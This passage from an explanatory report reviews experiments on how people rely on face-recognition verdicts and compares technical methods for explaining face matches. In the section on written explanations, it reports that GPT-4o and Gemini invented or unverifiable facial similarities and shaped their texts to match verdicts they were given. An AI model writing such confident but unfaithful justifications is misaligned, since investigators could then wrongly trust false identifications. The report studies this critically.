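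In two further experiments, Carragher and Hancock compared a system that was right on 92.9% of pairs with one that was right on 54.8%. They told participants the systems' accuracy in one experiment and withheld it in the other. Participants relied more on the better system even without being told the accuracy, so they have some ability to judge a system's quality from its verdicts, but they were much worse at judging single verdicts.

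The last of the five experiments provides the strongest evidence against the idea that a human will catch the machine's mistakes. One version of the system made errors only on pairs that more than 89% of people judged correctly without advice, yet participants often failed to correct those errors. People with advice did better than people without it whenever the system was more than 90% accurate, but on average they never matched the system's accuracy.

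### Who gains most from the advice

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trust explains why people given a system's advice remain less accurate than the system itself. In the study, 160 Americans judged 40 face pairs without help and another 40 with verdicts from a system that was right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. Before seeing the verdicts, 130 of them said they trusted the system to help and 30 said they didn't. The median gain was 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among those who didn't, and neither group's average accuracy reached the system's 95%.

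Participants also rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves. The more their trust exceeded their self-confidence, the more they tended to improve ($r_s=0.32$). Self-confidence did not correlate significantly with accuracy at any stage of the test, so people who overrule the software because they feel confident are not especially likely to be good at the task.

This result does not show that police should trust face searches more. Trust helped here because the system was right on 38 of every 40 pairs. When the perpetrator is missing from the gallery, a user who trusts the system is more likely to make a mistake than one who doesn't. The experiment also did not assign people to trust or distrust the system, so some other difference between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

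### Stated accuracy and similarity ratings

Vendors advertise accuracy figures, and a similarity score is the simplest extra information that software can supply. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested the effects of both in three online experiments. They used 200 pairs of greyscale male faces with the backgrounds removed, and verdicts from Facenet, a freely available neural network. Facenet was right on about 93% of the pairs, and all the errors were real mistakes it had made.

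In the first experiment, 94 people judged one set of face pairs without advice and three sets with advice from a system that was always about 93% accurate. The researchers told them that the system was 95% accurate for one set and 70% accurate for another, and gave no figure for the third. Participants did best when given no figure, but the differences among the three descriptions were not significant, so a high stated accuracy did little to improve their decisions. They did significantly better than without advice when the stated accuracy was 95% or no figure was given, while the improvement at 70% fell just short of significance. Individual performance varied widely. Without advice, 30 of the 94 participants were more accurate than the system.

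In the second experiment, with 78 people, Kokje and colleagues varied how often the two faces belonged to different people, comparing rates of 50%, 10% and 5%. Most laboratory tests use 50%, but such mismatches are rare at a border. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people became more inclined to say "match" when mismatches were rare. At the lowest rate, only two pairs in a set of 40 were mismatched, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on catching impostors.

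The third experiment added a similarity rating to the verdict. The researchers subtracted the network's distance between the faces from 1 and showed the result as a percentage, so a distance of 0.75 became a similarity of 25%. The 75 participants did 1.13% better with the rating than with the verdict alone, but only because they improved on pairs for which the verdict was right. They were also more certain of their answers overall when they saw the rating.

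Facenet's wrong verdicts had ratings close to the cut-off, so a borderline rating was a reason for doubt, but participants did not benefit from this information. Carragher and Hancock had also added similarity scores to the verdict in one of their experiments and found no clear advantage over the verdict alone. When Mueller and colleagues showed scores instead of verdicts in 2024, accuracy did not improve, but people's answers were less biased. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a number next to a verdict makes people more confident in the verdict, while a number alone makes them evaluate the faces. A police candidate list comes closer to showing a number alone, although being on the list already suggests a match.

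In all three experiments, people did much worse on pairs of faces where the system was wrong, by 29.2% in the third. The researchers interpret this as substantial overreliance, meaning that people accepted wrong advice. Some of the gap must have another cause, because faces that confuse a network may also confuse people. Their next paper reports the figures needed to check this.

### Advice on request or after a first decision

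If seeing the machine's verdict early shifts people's judgement, an obvious remedy is to delay it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of delaying it, using the same kind of faces and a system that was right 92.5% of the time. The researchers offered a bonus to the top tenth of performers.

In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the system's verdict or decide without it. They asked in about 27% of trials and then followed the advice more than when it appeared automatically, whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't ask, they avoided the system's mistakes but also missed its correct answers, so overall accuracy stayed about the same.

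In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for a similarity rating. They knew that the system called a pair a match if the rating was above 60%. They asked for a rating on 12% of pairs with correct verdicts and about 20% of pairs with wrong ones, which suggests they had some sense of which verdicts to question. After asking, they agreed with the system less. Their improvement on pairs with wrong verdicts was not significant, and they did worse on pairs with correct ones. People appear to have asked for a verdict when they were undecided and for a rating when they already doubted the verdict.

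In the third experiment, 86 people first decided on their own. The system's verdict appeared only if it contradicted their answer. They could then change the answer, and did so in 44% of these cases. The table compares this procedure with showing the verdict from the start. The totals are sums of the published percentages.

| Share of all decisions | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
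|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the system's mistake independently and saw no verdict | Not applicable | 1.92% |
| Total errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but leads people to reject more correct advice. The results in the table are more mixed. Acceptance of wrong verdicts fell, but rejection of correct ones also fell as a share of all decisions. The increase in rejected correct advice appears only among the disagreements, where people who had started with a wrong answer kept it 41% of the time after seeing a correct verdict. The share of decisions that agreed with a wrong verdict rose from 2.12% to 2.82%, because people who independently made the same mistake as the system got no prompt to reconsider. Overall accuracy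 did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. Participants with delayed advice averaged 93.17%, just above the system's 92.5%.

The decisions people made before seeing any verdict also show how much of the apparent overreliance comes from difficult faces. In those decisions, people were wrong on 10.6% of the pairs that the system got right and on 25.6% of those it got wrong. When the verdict was on screen from the start, the error rates work out at about 6% and 28%. In this experiment, correct advice removed a good share of people's errors, and wrong advice added few. The comparison for wrong advice is rough, because each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each condition. Even so, a low score on wrongly labelled pairs does not by itself show blind trust.

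Mistakes shared by the software and the reviewer are a particular problem in face searches, because a lookalike that the software ranks first will probably look right to the reviewer too. A procedure that flags a case only when the two disagree would miss these mistakes.

### Scores and criminal records next to a candidate's face

Most of the experiments so far used pairs of faces, but Stewart and Kukucka, at Towson University, simulated a police search. They took two probe images from surveillance footage in real investigations and found three similar-looking, presumably innocent people for each. In their study, reported in August 2025, 149 American adults rated each candidate's similarity to the probe from 1 to 7 and either named one as the perpetrator or answered "none of them".

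In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. The other task tested contextual bias, in which irrelevant information about a case or person changes a judgement of the physical evidence. For this task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates biographies. One had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the military.

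| Information next to the face | Mean similarity rating | Share of those naming someone who chose this candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar participants thought the faces were, but not whom they named. Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 a full point more similar to the perpetrator than the one with a score of 84, yet the 110 people who named someone spread their choices almost evenly. According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of information affected judgements. This is true of the similarity ratings, but only the biographies had a detectable effect on the final decision. Half of the 84 people who named someone in the biography task chose the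 man with the criminal record.

The difference between the tasks is hard to interpret. The faces with scores were all White and the faces with biographies were all Black. Most participants were White, and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart. A story may also influence people more than a number does. The three scores were all high, so a contrast between 98 and 40 might have had more effect. Many participants paid little attention, as only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check about what they had seen. Because every participant saw scores, the experiment can't show whether seeing three high scores made people more willing to name anyone at all.

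The perpetrator was never on the list, so naming anyone was an error. Still, 74% of participants named a candidate in the task with scores, and 57% in the task with biographies. These rates are a more direct warning for police than the effect of the scores, because a search without a threshold will regularly produce lists that don't include the perpetrator.

Dror and colleagues reported evidence in 2012 that a system's ranking can change professional identifications. They shuffled the results of fingerprint database searches before giving them to examiners, who believed the order came from the software. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. Face-search software also presents its candidates in a ranked list.

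Stewart and Kukucka recommend that face-search systems leave out biographical details, hide the scores and shuffle the candidates. Users who need the scores should see them only after recording a decision, and should document any later change. Another proposal is to add faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had died before it. Picking one of these faces would reveal an error that nobody would otherwise notice. Stewart and Kukucka did not test any of these measures, and the delayed-advice experiments suggest that hiding information may change the kind of errors people make more than the number.

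### Combining independent judgements

Advice fails partly because it changes the judgement it is supposed to support. The alternative, which researchers call fusion, is to have the person and the software judge separately and then combine their answers. Suppose an examiner rates a pair of faces at +1 on a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same), and the software's score converts to −2 on that scale. The average is −0.5, which leans towards "different" because the more certain judgement counts for more.

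In 2018, Phillips and colleagues tested fusion, which combines separate judgements of the same faces. Kokje and colleagues report that combining the judgements of one facial examiner and one algorithm in that study gave perfect accuracy, better than either achieved alone. No experiment in which people saw the algorithm's verdict before giving their own has produced a comparable gain. Averaging works when the examiner and the algorithm make different mistakes, because one can then outweigh the other's error. If the examiner has already moved towards the algorithm's answer, the average counts part of that answer twice.

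The perfect result was on one set of images and may not hold on others. It also came from an examiner rather than a patrol officer. Fusion also suits one-to-one comparisons better than searches. When software has picked a candidate out of millions, the examiner sees that face because it scored highly, so adding the score again supplies little independent evidence. A laboratory could still hide scores and ranks from the examiner and have someone else combine the results. Howard and colleagues consider this realistic for forensic work, where an examiner may have weeks or months, but not for an airport, where an officer has seconds.

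### From volunteers to police users

Almost all the participants were lay people, who are a reasonable stand-in for untrained police users. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Facial examiners are more accurate than lay people and tend to be more cautious about declaring a match, so they may be better at resisting a wrong verdict. However, the fingerprint study shows that expertise does not guarantee this, and none of these experiments measured how examiners respond to a face-recognition verdict.

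The photographs were also mostly clear and frontal, so the experiments probably understate the software's influence on people who work with poor images. Carragher and Hancock found that correct advice changed answers most on the pairs that people found hardest. In a 2022 study by Barragan and colleagues, people followed the system's verdict more when the faces were masked. When the probe image is blurred, the reviewer has less evidence to weigh against the software's verdict, and the software is also less reliable.

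In most of the tasks, participants judged one pair of faces with no other evidence, and mistakes had no consequences. No participant could check an alibi or look for a witness, as a detective can. A detective may also know things about the candidate that make a poor match look better. The systems in most of these experiments were right on more than 90% of pairs, so following them was usually the best policy, but a detective with a candidate list has no accuracy figure for the case at hand.

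## Technical methods for explaining a face match and tests of their accuracy

The people in those experiments saw a verdict or a score without a reason. Engineers have tried to supply reasons with heat maps, networks whose calculations a person can follow, and written descriptions of what two faces share. Most of this work concerns one-to-one comparison, but it also applies to searches because a search compares the probe with one gallery face at a time.

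### Why methods for image classifiers do not transfer directly

Most saliency methods come from research on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A classifier might give a picture a probability of 0.9 for "dog", and the saliency method finds the pixels that raised this probability. A face-recognition system has no such probability for "John Smith", because he was probably not among the people in its training photographs. It only computes an embedding for each image and measures the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.

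An explanation of a face match has to account for both images. *Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) cites earlier work in which the nose and the area around the eyes dominated nearly every comparison. A map of the regions that matter in one photograph would therefore look much the same for every candidate, and it would not explain why one candidate ranked above another.

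In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) define an explanation by the system's decision about a pair of faces. If the system declared a match, the explanation should mark the regions the system treated as similar, and if it declared a non-match, the regions the system treated as dissimilar. For a search, they want a separate map for each top candidate, showing where that face resembles the probe.

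Methods for explaining classifiers can be applied to face matching if the similarity score replaces the class probability. Lu and colleagues tried this with Grad-CAM, a popular method that draws its map from the last layers of a network. The adapted version produced unstable maps, and in their tests it was much worse than methods designed for pairs of faces at finding the pixels that mattered.

### Hiding parts of a face and scoring it again

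The simplest way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it and see what happens to the score. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, turned this idea into a method called CorrRISE. With the settings from their 2024 paper, it works as follows:

1. Make a mask for image A, which measures 112 by 112 pixels, by placing ten black squares of 30 by 30 pixels at random.
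2. Put the mask over image A, compute the embedding of what remains, and score it against the uncovered image B.
3. Repeat this with 1,000 different masks and record each score.
4. For every pixel, calculate the correlation between its visibility and the score across all the masks. A positive correlation marks the pixel as similar to the other face, and a negative one marks it as dissimilar.
5. Swap the images and repeat the procedure to get a map for image B.

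Black squares are placed on only one of the two face images at a time, because the network can mistakenly match two different people when both images have them.

An invented example with four masks and three regions shows the arithmetic. The first mask happens to cover only background.

| Mask | Eyes | Mouth | Cap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visible | Visible | Visible | 0.60 |
| 2 | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | 0.60 |
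| 3 | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | 0.30 |
| 4 | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | 0.10 |

Let $v_k$ be 1 if a region is visible under mask $k$ and 0 if it is hidden, and let $s_k$ be the score. The correlation is

$$
r=\frac{\sum_k (v_k-\bar v)(s_k-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (v_k-\bar v)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (s_k-\bar s)^2}} .
$$

The average score is 0.40 and the average visibility is 0.5, so for the eyes

$$
r=\frac{0.5(0.20)+0.5(0.20)+(-0.5)(-0.10)+(-0.5)(-0.30)}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{0.18}}=\frac{0.40}{0.424}\approx 0.94 .
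$$

The same calculation gives 0.24 for the mouth and −0.24 for the cap. The map would show the eyes as strongly similar, the mouth as weakly similar and the cap as dissimilar.

A correlation doesn't depend on how much the score changed. If the four scores had been 0.42, 0.42, 0.39 and 0.37, the correlations would be the same, although hiding the eyes would have lowered the average score by 0.04 instead of 0.40. The map ranks the regions of a face, but a reader can't tell from it whether the faces would still have matched with the brightest region hidden.

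CorrRISE needs only the scores, so a defence expert could use it on a vendor's product without seeing any code, provided that the software accepts altered images and returns a score for each. It takes a lot of computing time, since each pair of images requires about 2,000 runs of the network. xFace, another method of this kind, covers the face more systematically and needs 2,260 runs for a single map.

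Lu and colleagues also ran a necessary but easy-to-pass check of whether CorrRISE would produce a convincing map regardless of the network. A method that always highlighted the middle of the picture, for example, would look sensible on most faces. When they replaced the network's trained values with random ones, the maps became meaningless, so the method depends on what the network learned.

With a working network, the maps for matching pairs mostly highlighted eyes, noses and mouths, though one pair depended more on a cheek and another on an open mouth. Hats, face masks and backgrounds tended to appear as dissimilar.

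### Tracing the score back through the network

Anyone who has the network itself can avoid the thousands of runs by using gradients. The gradient of the score at a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks, calculates the gradient for every pixel in one pass from the output back to the image.

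Huber and colleagues introduced xSSAB in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023). The method adds a layer that computes the cosine similarity score to the end of the network, then uses gradients to trace the score back to the pixels. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi write in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) that such gradients can fluctuate sharply or vanish on the way back, which makes the explanation maps noisy.

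Their alternative, FGGB, starts from the embedding instead of the score. For each of the $N$ numbers in the embedding, it computes a separate map of the pixels that affect that number. It drops the signs of the gradients and scales every map to the same overall size. If $\tilde G_k$ is the map for the $k$-th number, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the two embeddings and $t$ is the match threshold, the final map is

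$$
S=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\tilde G_k\left(w_k-\frac{t}{N}\right),\qquad
w_k=\frac{u_k v_k}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert} .
$$

FGGB connects each weight $w_k$, a term of the cosine, to a place on the face. The weights add up to the cosine, so the bracketed terms add up to $\cos\theta-t$, the amount by which the pair's cosine is above or below the threshold. Positive areas of $S$ form the similarity map, and negative areas form the dissimilarity map.

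One weakness of the formula is that its terms can change while the cosine stays the same. Turning both toy embeddings from the first section by 45 degrees leaves their cosine at 0.96 but changes its two terms from 0.48 and 0.48 to −0.02 and 0.98. FGGB weights its maps by these terms, so two networks that give identical scores to every pair of faces could produce different explanations. CorrRISE uses only the scores, so it would give both networks the same map if it used the same masks.

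Lu and colleagues describe FGGB as model-agnostic, meaning that it works with different kinds of network. It still needs the gradients of the embedding, which can't be computed without the network's architecture and trained values. A police force that buys compiled software therefore can't use FGGB or xSSAB unless the vendor builds them in. If the force ran them on a freely available network instead, the explanation would be of a different system from the one that made the match, as happened with the substitute model that the German burglary analysts saw.

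### Networks that compare patches

Some researchers would rather build a network whose score is already made up of parts that people can understand. The usual objection is that such a network would be less accurate.

An early example for faces is xCos, which Lin and colleagues published in 2021. It adds a trained module to the end of a face-recognition network and reports a similarity for each patch of the face and how much attention the patch receives. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* that, by the end of the network, each patch's numbers can depend on the whole image, so a high similarity for the nose might partly reflect the eyes.

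Their own network, RRFNet, prevents this by cutting the image up first. One version uses 33 overlapping patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and another uses five patches of 56 by 56. The network turns each patch into an embedding without access to the rest of the face. The average of these patch embeddings is the embedding of the face. If $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the embedding of patch $i$ in image A, $\mathbf{b}_j$ is that of patch $j$ in image B, and each image has $m$ patches, the score becomes

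$$
\cos\theta=\frac{1}{m^2\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{a}}\rVert\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{b}}\rVert}\sum_{i,\,j}\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_j ,
$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{b}}$ are the two averages and the sum runs over every pairing of a patch in A with a patch in B. The score is a sum of contributions from pairs of patches, so nobody has to estimate afterwards what each pair contributed.

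RRFNet was about as accurate as conventional networks in the published tests. Ozturk and colleagues trained the networks on the same images and compared them on seven datasets of face pairs. Two widely used models, ArcFace and AdaFace, averaged 95.09% and 95.28%. The best version of RRFNet with small patches averaged 95.20%, and the best one with large patches averaged 95.69%. The largest improvement was on a dataset that varies facial hair, where the large-patch version scored 96.52% and AdaFace scored 94.82%. An older patch-based design, BagNet, averaged at most 92.75%, so the objection about accuracy had some basis.

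These differences are small, and all seven datasets test one-to-one comparison. A difference of half a percentage point on such datasets is weak evidence of how often the network would pick the wrong person from a gallery of millions.

RRFNet takes longer to train than a conventional network with xFace, but much less time to explain a match. Training took 81 hours for the small-patch version and 49 hours for the large-patch one, compared with 17 for ArcFace. On an ordinary processor, the small-patch version compared two images and explained the result in 0.29 seconds, and the large-patch version took 0.21. ArcFace needed 0.11 seconds without an explanation, 0.52 with xSSAB and 61 with xFace. At that rate, explaining a list of 50 candidates with xFace would take about 50 minutes.

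The score is only partly readable, however. Each image has 33 patches, so the score is a sum of 1,089 products, many of which compare different parts of the face. Ozturk and colleagues found that when two images showed the same person, a patch's closest counterpart was often somewhere else on the face. In a dataset with large changes of pose, only 20% of patches had their closest counterpart in the same position. A bright nose on a heat map therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the two noses are alike. The network also turns each patch into 512 numbers that are as hard to interpret as any other embedding, so the explanation doesn't show which features within a patch affected the score.

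### What deletion and insertion tests measure

Heat maps from different methods often differ for the same pair of faces. In an example from Lu and colleagues, CorrRISE and xFace highlight a candidate's nose and beard, while xSSAB gives more weight to the eyebrows. Nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so we can't tell by looking at the maps which is faithful, meaning which reflects what the network computed.

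The most common test checks a saliency map by measuring how the network's performance changes when pixels are hidden or revealed. In the deletion test, researchers hide pixels in order of importance, starting with those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, recognition should get worse quickly. They plot performance against the share of hidden pixels and take the area under the curve, so a lower number is better. The insertion test starts with a blank image and reveals the most important pixels first, so a higher number is better.

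Ozturk and colleagues ran both tests on pairs showing the same person and measured the similarity score after each step. The table gives their results for LFW, a public set of about 13,000 photographs, and CFP-FP, which has large differences in pose.

| Method | LFW deletion (lower is better) | LFW insertion (higher is better) | CFP-FP deletion | CFP-FP insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace with a random map | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.600 | 0.601 |
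| ArcFace with xSSAB | 0.481 | 0.660 | 0.476 | 0.588 |
| ArcFace with xFace | 0.282 | 0.787 | 0.262 | 0.805 |
| xCos | 0.250 | 0.647 | 0.354 | 0.532 |
| RRFNet, small patches | 0.199 | 0.822 | 0.166 | 0.852 |
| RRFNet, large patches | 0.223 | 0.819 | 0.208 | 0.829 |

RRFNet did best on all four measures, but it is a different network from ArcFace, so part of its lead could come from how its scores change when pixels are missing. Comparing xSSAB with the random map avoids this problem because both were tested on ArcFace, and on insertion xSSAB did no better than the random map. Average scores also hide the pairs for which xFace's map did no better than a random one, and an investigator who receives a single map cannot tell whether it is one of these.

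The best method depends on whether it must explain why the network accepted a pair of faces or why it rejected one. Lu and colleagues tested four methods with a deletion metric that measures recognition accuracy instead of the similarity score, so lower scores are better. For matching pairs in LFW, CorrRISE performed best at 23.37%, slightly ahead of FGGB at 25.67% and far ahead of Grad-CAM at 50.00%. For pairs showing different people, CorrRISE's dissimilarity maps performed worst of the four at 79.64%, compared with 44.99% for FGGB.

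The result also depends on details of the test. In the 2023 version of the CorrRISE study, MinPlus beat xFace on the LFW deletion test, with a score of 29.98% against 35.21% (lower is better). In the 2024 version, xFace beat MinPlus, with 25.54% against 29.74%. The later test smoothed every map before ranking its pixels to make the comparison fairer, because gradient methods produce scattered dots. Other settings may have changed as well.

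A good deletion score is evidence that the marked pixels mattered to this network when a blur or a black patch replaced them. It doesn't show which property of those pixels mattered, such as the shape of the nose or a shadow beside it. The test may also favour methods like CorrRISE and xFace, which themselves find important pixels by hiding them. A map can get a perfect score on a pair that the system has wrongly matched, because the test doesn't check whether the photographs show the same person.

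### Faces that differ in one known place

Williford and colleagues built a test with a known answer by altering 561 photographs of 95 people. They replaced one region of each face at a time, such as the nose, mouth or eyebrows, with a synthetic version. Doing this for eight regions produced 4,488 altered images. Each altered face differs from the original in only one region, so a network that tells the two apart must be using that region.

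The explanation method receives a probe photograph, another photograph of the same person, and an altered version of that second photograph. It must mark the pixels in the probe that make it match the real person and not the altered one. The test then replaces the marked pixels with pixels from an altered version of the probe, which the method was not given. If the method marked the right area, the face-recognition network will recognise the probe as the altered person. To stop methods from marking the entire face, the test limits how many pixels they may mark outside the altered region.

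With that limit at 1%, the best method on one large network, DISE, changed the identity in 43.8% of cases, compared with between 13% and 17% for three older methods. With the limit at 5%, DISE succeeded in 81.6% of cases. Like CorrRISE, DISE hides small areas of the face, but it uses information from inside the network to choose which areas to hide.

Another new method, Subtree EBP, traces activity inside the network. It found altered noses about as well as DISE did, but at the 1% limit it located altered eyebrows in 6.5% of cases, compared with 72.3% for DISE. Williford and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't represent eyebrows separately from eyes, so a method that follows the network's own units can't separate them either. Examiners' feature lists treat eyebrows separately, so a faithful explanation may not fit those categories.

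A good result on this test is stronger evidence than a good deletion score, because the researchers know where the faces differ. But the result applies only to artificial lookalikes. Williford and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between real lookalikes are subtle and rarely confined to one compact feature.

The test also leaves out the cases that matter most to a wrongly matched person. The researchers had to remove every case in which the network couldn't reliably tell the original face from the altered one, because there was no distinction to explain. This left 543 of 3,648 cases for the large network. The test therefore measures only explanations of correct distinctions, whereas a false match happens when the network fails to distinguish two people.

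### Explanations in words

A heat map requires some interpretation, and a written explanation seems easier to use. It can come about in two very different ways.

In *Found in Translation* (2025), software calculates how much each area of the face, such as the nose, contributed to the cosine similarity score and puts the results in a table. A language model then describes this table in sentences. The text can be no more faithful to the face-recognition system than the table is, and the language model may add mistakes, but the text is based on a measurement of that system.

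The other way is to show both photographs to a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and replies in text. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok-4 to explain AdaFace's results on difficult pairs. GPT-4o pointed to cues such as the shape of the eyebrows, the bridge of the nose, wrinkles and the jawline, and it corrected some of AdaFace's errors. Gemini failed to give meaningful explanations.

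That last result is useful, but it also shows that GPT-4o was making its own assessment of the photographs, not explaining AdaFace's. Its text does not meet Phillips and Przybocki's standard of Explanation Accuracy because it does not describe how AdaFace reached its score. A reader who sees AdaFace's score above GPT-4o's text could easily assume that the text gives the reasons for the score.

Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, examined such explanations under conditions closer to police work. They used 10,000 face pairs from IJB-S, a dataset with surveillance imagery and extreme changes of pose. Half of the pairs showed the same person. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer "match", "non-match" or "uncertain" and explain the answer. In some tests, the models also received scores from face-recognition systems, either alone or with the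 systems' decisions.

| Model and information supplied | Same-person pairs correct | Different-person pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with scores | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o with scores and decisions | 75.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with scores and decisions | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Commercial face-recognition system alone | 99.69% | 100% |

The commercial system, which could not explain its matches, was more accurate than any of the models that could. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so later models may do better, but a police force would understandably keep the commercial system and add written explanations to its matches.

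Even when the models gave the right answer, their explanations frequently mentioned features that the photographs didn't show or that nobody could verify. In one example, GPT-4o correctly matched a profile to a frontal view and listed the forehead, jawline, nose, hairline, ear structure and eyebrows as similar. The explanation included a caveat that the change of angle affected how well some features could be seen. Sony and colleagues highlighted parts of it as impossible to verify. They do not report how often such problems occurred across the 10,000 pairs, so "frequently" is their judgement rather than a measured rate.

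What they did measure is the evidential strength of the text. They first told GPT-4o the truth about 13,200 training pairs and had it write an explanation for each. Software converted every text into a list of numbers, and the researchers fitted one statistical model to the texts about the same person ($P_0$) and another to the texts about different people ($P_1$). For a new explanation with numbers $z$, written without knowledge of the truth, they calculated

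$$
\Lambda(z)=\frac{P_0(z)}{P_1(z)},\qquad \text{strength}=\frac{\Lambda(z)}{1+\Lambda(z)} .
$$

This $\Lambda$ is a likelihood ratio for the text, and a ratio of 4 gives a strength of 0.8.

The calculation uses only the text, not the photographs. An explanation full of confident, invented similarities therefore gets a high value, because it resembles the training texts about matching pairs. Sony and colleagues call their measure a proxy for reliability, not a measure of faithfulness. It shows how clearly a text argues for a match, which is useful for comparing prompts, but it can't detect invented details, such as a false description of an ear.

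Results from Sony and colleagues also suggest that the models fit their texts to the verdict they receive. The researchers measured how cleanly texts about same-person pairs separated from those about different-person pairs, on a scale where higher is better. GPT-4o's texts scored 0.22 when it received only the images and 0.18 when it also received scores from six systems. Separation rose to 0.25 when it received those systems' decisions as well, and was 0.28 with the score and decision of one strong system and 0.30 with the true answer. The decisions made the texts more consistent, but the researchers found that neither scores nor decisions reliably made them more faithful to the photographs. If a vision-language model receives the verdict before writing a report, the report's agreement with that verdict is not independent support for it.

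Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, tried to improve written explanations of face matches by combining several models. Four open models each judged 200,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), giving a score between 0 and 1 and a written justification. One model then made a final judgement using the results from two others. In one condition it saw only their scores, and in the rest it also saw their justifications, the photographs, or both.

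The best single model, Gemma, had an equal error rate of 1.30%, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match and missed-match rates are equal. The best combination lowered this to 1.06%. The results were nearly the same without the written justifications.

The same study reports that these models beat dedicated face-recognition networks, which had equal error rates of about 5.6%. That figure is hard to believe, since Ozturk and colleagues measured 99.8% accuracy on LFW for one of the same networks. The dedicated networks missed about 6% of true matches whether the permitted false match rate was one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, which suggests that the same pairs failed at both settings for a reason unrelated to the threshold, perhaps because the software had cropped the wrong face. Even if the figures are correct, the dedicated networks did better at the stricter setting, where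 Gemma missed 21% of true matches. LFW is also public, so its photographs may have been in the models' training data.

The study's close reading of individual explanations is more informative. Estrada-Real and colleagues deliberately chose confident errors and borderline cases, so these examples show what can happen but not how often. In one false match, Gemma gave two different people a score of 0.92 and described their eye shape, the bridge and tip of their noses, and their mouths as nearly identical. The researchers judged this explanation specific, coherent and grounded in the images.

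In a second false match, all the models gave high scores. The similarities they listed were real but not distinctive enough to tell one person from another.

Written explanations were better at exposing a cruder mistake. Some LFW photographs contain several faces, and a model would sometimes compare the wrong ones. In one case, the justifications from two models showed which people they had compared, which the scores alone would not have shown, and the third model used this to overrule their low scores. In another case, the third model made the error itself by comparing two people who were both in the first photograph.

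### Why a faithful explanation can support a false match

A face search ranks people by resemblance, and some innocent people do resemble the perpetrator. A faithful explanation of such a match will point to real similarities, because those similarities produced the score. The false matches in that study show this limit, and better methods would not remove it.

Lu and colleagues show the same result with CorrRISE maps of two cases in which a network wrongly matched a probe to a lookalike. The maps mark the nose and mouth as similar and contain no clearly dissimilar region. They may explain the network's error correctly, but an officer who used them to check the match would find that the noses and mouths do look alike and might become more confident in the wrong identification.

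In the first section's hypothetical search of ten million people, about ten innocent people scored above the threshold. CorrRISE could produce a map for each of them, highlighting regions where their face resembles the one in the probe. If the perpetrator was also in the gallery, his map would highlight such regions too. They might well be brighter, as they were for the true matches in Lu and colleagues' two examples, but the investigator couldn't rely on this with a blurred probe or an old custody photograph.

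A network like RRFNet is easier to interpret but has the same problem. Its contributions add up to the score, so a lookalike who scores as high as the perpetrator has contributions with the same total. They could be distributed differently over the face, but Ozturk and colleagues do not show that the distribution separates lookalikes from true matches. When they blurred the most important regions in pairs of different people, usually the eyes and nose, the scores fell sharply. Blurring had a similar effect on pairs of the same person, so false matches depend largely on the same regions as true matches.

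An investigator needs information beyond the match score to tell a lookalike from the perpetrator. The original photograph may show a scar or the shape of an ear that is lost in a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. An alibi is evidence independent of the face. It would also help to know how many other people resemble the probe as closely as the candidate does.

Explanations are more useful when a candidate scored high for a bad reason than when the score reflects a real resemblance. In one of Lu and colleagues' searches, the maps for the fourth and fifth candidates highlighted their glasses. This gives an investigator grounds to discount both men, since anyone can wear similar glasses. If the map for the top candidate highlights the nose and mouth, it shows where the resemblance lies, but the search had already selected that candidate for resembling the probe.

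## Experiments that add explanations to machine advice

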